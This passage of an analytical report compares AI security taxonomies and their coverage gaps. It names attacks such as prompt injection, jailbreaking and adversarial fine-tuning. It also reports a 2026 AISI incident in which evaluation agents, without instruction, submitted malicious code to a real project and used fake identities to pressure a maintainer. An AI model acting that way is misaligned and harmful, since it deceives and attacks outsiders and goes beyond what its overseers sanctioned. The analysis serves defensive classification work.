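By this count, ATLAS covers 11 of the 16 attacks (69%) and NIST covers 14 (88%). Some results would change under the four labels, though. Kiribuchi and colleagues link the whole group of attacks on training data to a broad ATLAS technique, AML.T0024, so attribute and property inference arguably have a vague entry instead of none. The NIST code for Rowhammer is model extraction, but an attacker who can change bits in memory might want to damage a model instead of copying it.

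NIST's categories cover more but also overlap more. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their single prompt injection category to six NIST codes. They note that two of these, indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and misaligned outputs (NISTAML.027), describe the same attack in terms of different objectives, so two analysts could easily choose different codes for it.

Adversarial fine-tuning is the most important of the six gaps because neither list includes it. It matters to any company that lets customers train its model further. A percentage doesn't show which vulnerabilities matter most to a particular company. It counts Rowhammer and prompt injection equally, even though the company with the email assistant has much more reason to worry about prompt injection.

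### Threats from incidents, papers and code

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) searched a wider range of sources for threats missing from ATLAS. It collected 93 threats: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It also examined 854 code repositories. A system built on a ChatGPT model extracted attack methods, vulnerabilities and the affected stages of development from more than 300 papers.

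They report several threats beyond what ATLAS covered, including:

- stealing models through the interfaces of commercial language models
- leaks of training data that a model has memorised
- jailbreaks in which the attacker asks the model to compare possible prompts and uses its preferences to improve the next attempt

Whether these count as gaps depends on the level of detail. The comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues lists ATLAS techniques for extracting a model (AML.T0024.002), leaking data from a language model (AML.T0057) and jailbreaking (AML.T0054). All three threats fit these techniques, so ATLAS probably lacked only the specific method or a documented case. A team that builds defences against jailbreaks may need a separate entry for the preference method, but an auditor almost certainly doesn't.

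The sample is also skewed towards novel threats, since 59% of the threats came from papers. The most common problems in the code repositories were denial of service, improper input validation and buffer overflows, which security teams knew about long before language models.

The results need checking before anyone proposes new entries based on them. For example, Foundjem and colleagues cite GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design best known for image recognition. GPT-2 is a language model that uses a different design, the transformer. The mistake doesn't invalidate the list of threats, but a person should compare each supposed gap with the current ATLAS definitions.

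### Cisco's case for a new framework

Cisco, which sells network and security products, published its own taxonomy in December 2025. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that existing lists each cover only part of the problem. In their view, ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't prescribe controls, the NIST taxonomy gives too little help with daily operations, and a top-ten list is too short. They want one framework to cover both attacks and harmful content.

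The framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Twenty-five of the subtechniques are categories of harmful content, from profanity to unauthorised medical advice. The framework also has separate codes for instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

Chang and colleagues rated each framework "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP | Cisco |
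|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Life of the system | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Several agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Text, images, sound and other inputs | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven dimensions, and no other list gets more than one. That is unsurprising, because Cisco chose the dimensions to match its own framework's design. The ratings also don't measure how many real findings each list would leave without a code.

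The "no" ATLAS gets for agents and tools looks too harsh. MITRE added techniques for poisoning an agent's context and changing its configuration in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. ATLAS still had little on groups of agents, so "partial" would have been fairer. The complaint about controls is more reasonable, since ATLAS only suggests mitigations.

None of the 25 content categories in Cisco's new framework covers the recruitment model's unfair scores. The closest is "hate speech", but a low score is not speech. A company that replaced AVID with Cisco's framework would therefore lose its only clear code for that finding.

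### Failures of reasoning

Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, proposes a list called CCS-7 for attacks that use ordinary-looking input to distort a model's reasoning. Aydin tested seven types of model in 12,180 trials and also ran a study with 151 people. The rates below are medians across the models without any added defence, and the OWASP codes are Aydin's own choices:

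| CCS-7 category | In plain words | Attack success rate | OWASP code (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS-1 Authority Hallucination | The model invents facts or sources and presents them confidently | 93% | LLM09 Misinformation |
| CCS-2 Context Poisoning | Biased information gradually changes its position | 87% | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning |
| CCS-3 Goal Misalignment Loops | Conflicting goals lead to an answer that meets neither | 67% | LLM06 Excessive Agency |
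| CCS-4 Identity Confusion | A role-play gets it to ignore its limits | 22% | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| CCS-5 Source Interference | It treats false claims in the conversation as facts | 56% | LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, LLM05 Improper Output Handling |
| CCS-6 Cognitive Overflow | Irrelevant material hides what matters | 93% | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption |
| CCS-7 Attention Hijacking | Emotional wording changes its recommendation | 94% | LLM01 Prompt Injection |

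Aydin matched all seven to entries in both OWASP's list and ATLAS, but several of the matches are vague. A study that counted only missing entries would miss this and report complete coverage. Unbounded Consumption concerns missing limits on cost and use, but a model can overlook an important fact in a long document at no extra cost. Excessive Agency is also a poor match for conflicting goals, because a model with no tools can have those too.

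If a vulnerability's code is vague, a company may choose a control meant for a different problem. This is a particular risk with AI models because the same defence can help one model and harm another. In Aydin's tests, the effect ranged from 96% fewer failures to 135% more. For Source Interference, the median result was about a third more failures. A company should therefore test a defence on its own model before relying on it.

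The risk scores in the study are harder to use than the success rates. Aydin rescales the seven scores so that the lowest is always 0 and the highest 10, so Identity Confusion gets an inherent risk of 0 even though the attack worked 22% of the time. Aydin also gives all seven categories the same impact, so the scores don't show which failure would do the most damage.

### Checking whether a gap still exists

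Anyone who proposes a taxonomy has a reason to find gaps in the others. Cisco's reason is partly commercial, and Aydin wants to establish a new discipline called cognitive cybersecurity. Kiribuchi and colleagues say they don't want to replace existing work, but they also need their guide to add something. The gaps they report may still be real, but a reader should check each one against the latest version of the list before acting on it.

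| Reported gap | Source | Later or existing coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and their tools in ATLAS | Chang and colleagues | MITRE had added relevant techniques in September 2025 and added more in 2026 |
| Images and sound in OWASP's lists | Chang and colleagues | The 2025 edition already covered some risks of models that handle more than text, according to Kiribuchi and colleagues |
| Gradual poisoning of a conversation, which Aydin could match only to tampering with training data or a model in ATLAS | Aydin | Largely closed for agents in September 2025 by AI Agent Context Poisoning |
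| Theft of commercial language models in ATLAS | Foundjem and colleagues | ATLAS already had a broader technique |
| Five attacks in ATLAS | Kiribuchi and colleagues | None was among the techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 |
| Code injection and adversarial fine-tuning in the NIST taxonomy | Kiribuchi and colleagues | Still open in the current edition, from 2025 |

The gaps in coverage of agents closed fastest. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE expanded ATLAS in the areas of agents and language models, and NIST focused its November 2026 draft on attacks on agents. Attribute inference and Rowhammer get less attention, so companies may wait longer for the codes they need for them.

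### Sorting the gaps by cause

Gaps have different causes, and a new code would fix only some of them:

| Cause | Example | Closest entry | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | An agent deletes files without being asked | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | A code for the agent's behaviour |
| Several agents interact | Two agents approve each other's orders | ASI08 Cascading Failures | Logs that show what each agent did |
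| Attack through images or sound | A recording contains an instruction that the assistant obeys | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | A more specific entry for each medium |
| Older predictive model | The recruitment model scores women lower | E0101 Group Fairness | A database that accepts the report |
| Hosted service reports little | A provider changes a filter during a test | Depends on the missing facts | More disclosure by the provider |
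| Harm to outsiders | A stranger receives a deceptive message from an agent | A taxonomy of harms to people | A record of who was affected |

ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy deliberately leave out failures that don't involve an attacker. That boundary is sensible, but many companies use these lists as if they covered everything that can go wrong. CWE can cover some accidents, such as those an agent causes when it has more access than it needs.

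Interactions between agents are hard to classify because each agent may work as designed. In the example with the two agents, one checks that an order has approval and the other approves whatever the first has checked. Nobody can find the fault by testing them separately. Cisco has several codes for attacks involving more than one agent, such as introducing a rogue agent, but they are meant for deliberate attacks. OWASP's Cascading Failures fits an accident better.

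A separate code for images and sound is useful if it leads to a different fix. A filter that reads only text can't find an instruction in a recording, so a security team has good reason to count those cases separately. A manager who only needs to know that the assistant follows instructions from untrusted sources can use the general code.

Coverage of older predictive models, such as those that score applicants or detect fraud, has shrunk. AVID limited itself to general-purpose AI in 2026, which removed a place to report problems with these models, and OWASP's two AI lists were never meant for them. The models are still used to make decisions about people, and nothing suggests that the attacks or biases have disappeared.

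Testers of hosted services may be unable to tell which code applies, even when the list includes the right one. If an assistant leaks information more often on Tuesday than on Monday, for example, the cause could be a new model, a changed temperature or a weaker filter, and the provider may not reveal which. Adding more codes to the list would not help the tester identify the cause.

Security lists also focus mostly on the system and its owner. A stranger who receives a deceptive message from somebody else's agent isn't a user, and can be harmed even if none of their data leaks. CVSS could score such a case at 0. AVID's codes for socioeconomic or psychological safety may cover part of the harm, and the MIT and CSET taxonomies are better suited to the rest.

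### Coding the UK incident

Several of these causes combined in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations.

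In the most serious case, an agent trying to complete the challenge submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told the agent to attack the project. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The coding below is an independent exercise, not AISI's own classification:

| List | Closest entry | Does it fit? |
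|---|---|---|
| CVE | None | No. The code was never accepted, and AISI's test set-up wasn't a public product |
| CWE 5.0 | CWE-250, more access than the task requires | Partly. It describes the open internet access but not what the agent chose to do with it |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | Only for instructions that the agent planted for other AI systems |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | NISTAML.027, misaligned outputs | No. It describes an attack on a model, and nobody attacked this one |
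| OWASP list for language models | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Yes |
| OWASP list for agents | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Yes |
| OWASP list for agents | ASI10 Rogue Agents | Partly. The agent wasn't compromised, and it pursued the goal it had been given |
| AVID | L05 Evaluation | Yes for the stage, but no effect code describes an attempted attack on strangers |
| Cisco | AISubtech-18.1.1, generation of spam, scams or social engineering | Partly. It fits the fake identities but treats them as misuse by a person |

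The result in ATLAS depends on whom the analyst treats as the attacker. If it is the agent, ATLAS and especially ATT&CK have codes for much of what it did, because people have long attacked software projects in similar ways. Those codes would help the maintainer recognise the next attempt. AISI, however, has to treat the agent as the system that failed, and neither list explains that failure. Version 20 of ATT&CK adds a campaign that MITRE describes as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but "assisted" implies that people were in charge.

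The NIST code "misaligned outputs" covers outputs that an attacker causes. This incident had no attacker, so using the code would wrongly suggest that AISI should look for one. The code is still the easiest to choose by mistake because of its name. AISI (2026) uses *alignment* to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits, and the incident was a failure of alignment in that sense.

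The best description of the agent's uninstructed actions comes from outside the security lists. They fit the definition of an "SI control incident" from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, which includes actions that compromise *implicit* policies or controls as well as explicit ones. The actions can therefore qualify even though AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. But the definition is part of a set of voluntary practices and has no code to search for in a database. MIT's risk taxonomy does have a numbered subdomain, 7.1, for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals. It fits reasonably well, although this agent's goal came from AISI.

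MIT's taxonomy also covers whether the AI caused the harm intentionally, and the evidence on that is mixed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the evaluation in simulation with the model behind most of the actions. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

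An analyst should record what the agent did and keep its apparent motive in a separate note. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other providers, which is a good reason to create a code for the general type of failure rather than for one product.

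Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but the usual confidence interval would be misleading because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The rate also combines very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The other 2 came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35.

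An entry for the incident might read: "An agent under evaluation tried to insert malicious code into a real project without instructions from its operator or an attacker. OWASP: LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency; ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation (2026 edition). CWE-250 (CWE 5.0) for unrestricted internet access. No suitable ATLAS or NIST code for the cause." Including the last sentence lets someone search for similar cases later and count them.

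AISI found fixes despite the missing codes. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

### Whether to widen a list or start another

The lists' maintainers can reasonably reply that a list has to be narrow to be usable. ATLAS helps defenders because every technique is something an attacker might do. If MITRE added biased scores and invented refund policies, a security team would have to sort through entries for problems it can't detect or block. A longer list also gives two analysts more chances to choose different codes for the same finding.

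This is a good argument for keeping ATLAS about attacks, but a weaker one for leaving out adversarial fine-tuning, which is an attack and so already within the list's scope. The reply also works only if users know where that scope ends. If a reporting form requires an ATLAS code, people will feel pressure to invent an attacker, so the form should also offer "no suitable entry" and a space to explain.

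Adopting another taxonomy creates work that its authors don't have to do. For a company that already uses seven lists, an eighth can mean maintaining seven more tables of links. Recoding 300 old findings at five minutes each would take 25 hours, before a second person checks anything. The company would have to repeat some of that work whenever the new list changes, and Cisco intends to keep updating its framework as threats emerge.

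Proposing an entry for an existing list usually takes less work for everyone. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has made it easier for outsiders to submit techniques and case studies to ATLAS, which has monthly releases, so an accepted proposal needn't wait long. NIST is also still taking comments on its draft. Xander Davies of AISI, who co-wrote the draft, also worked on the investigation of the July incident, so he is familiar with the problem. But Vassilev and colleagues define the draft's subject as attacks, so an agent that acts without an attacker would have to be covered elsewhere unless the draft's scope were widened.

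A new entry is worth proposing if it would change what somebody does, such as which repair an engineer chooses or which team receives the report. Uninstructed attacks by agents meet this standard because screening incoming documents would not have stopped the agent at AISI, while limiting its internet access might have. Until a public list has a suitable code, a company can use a local label, such as "LOCAL-01: agent exceeds its task without instruction", with a one-sentence definition and a date for checking the public lists again.
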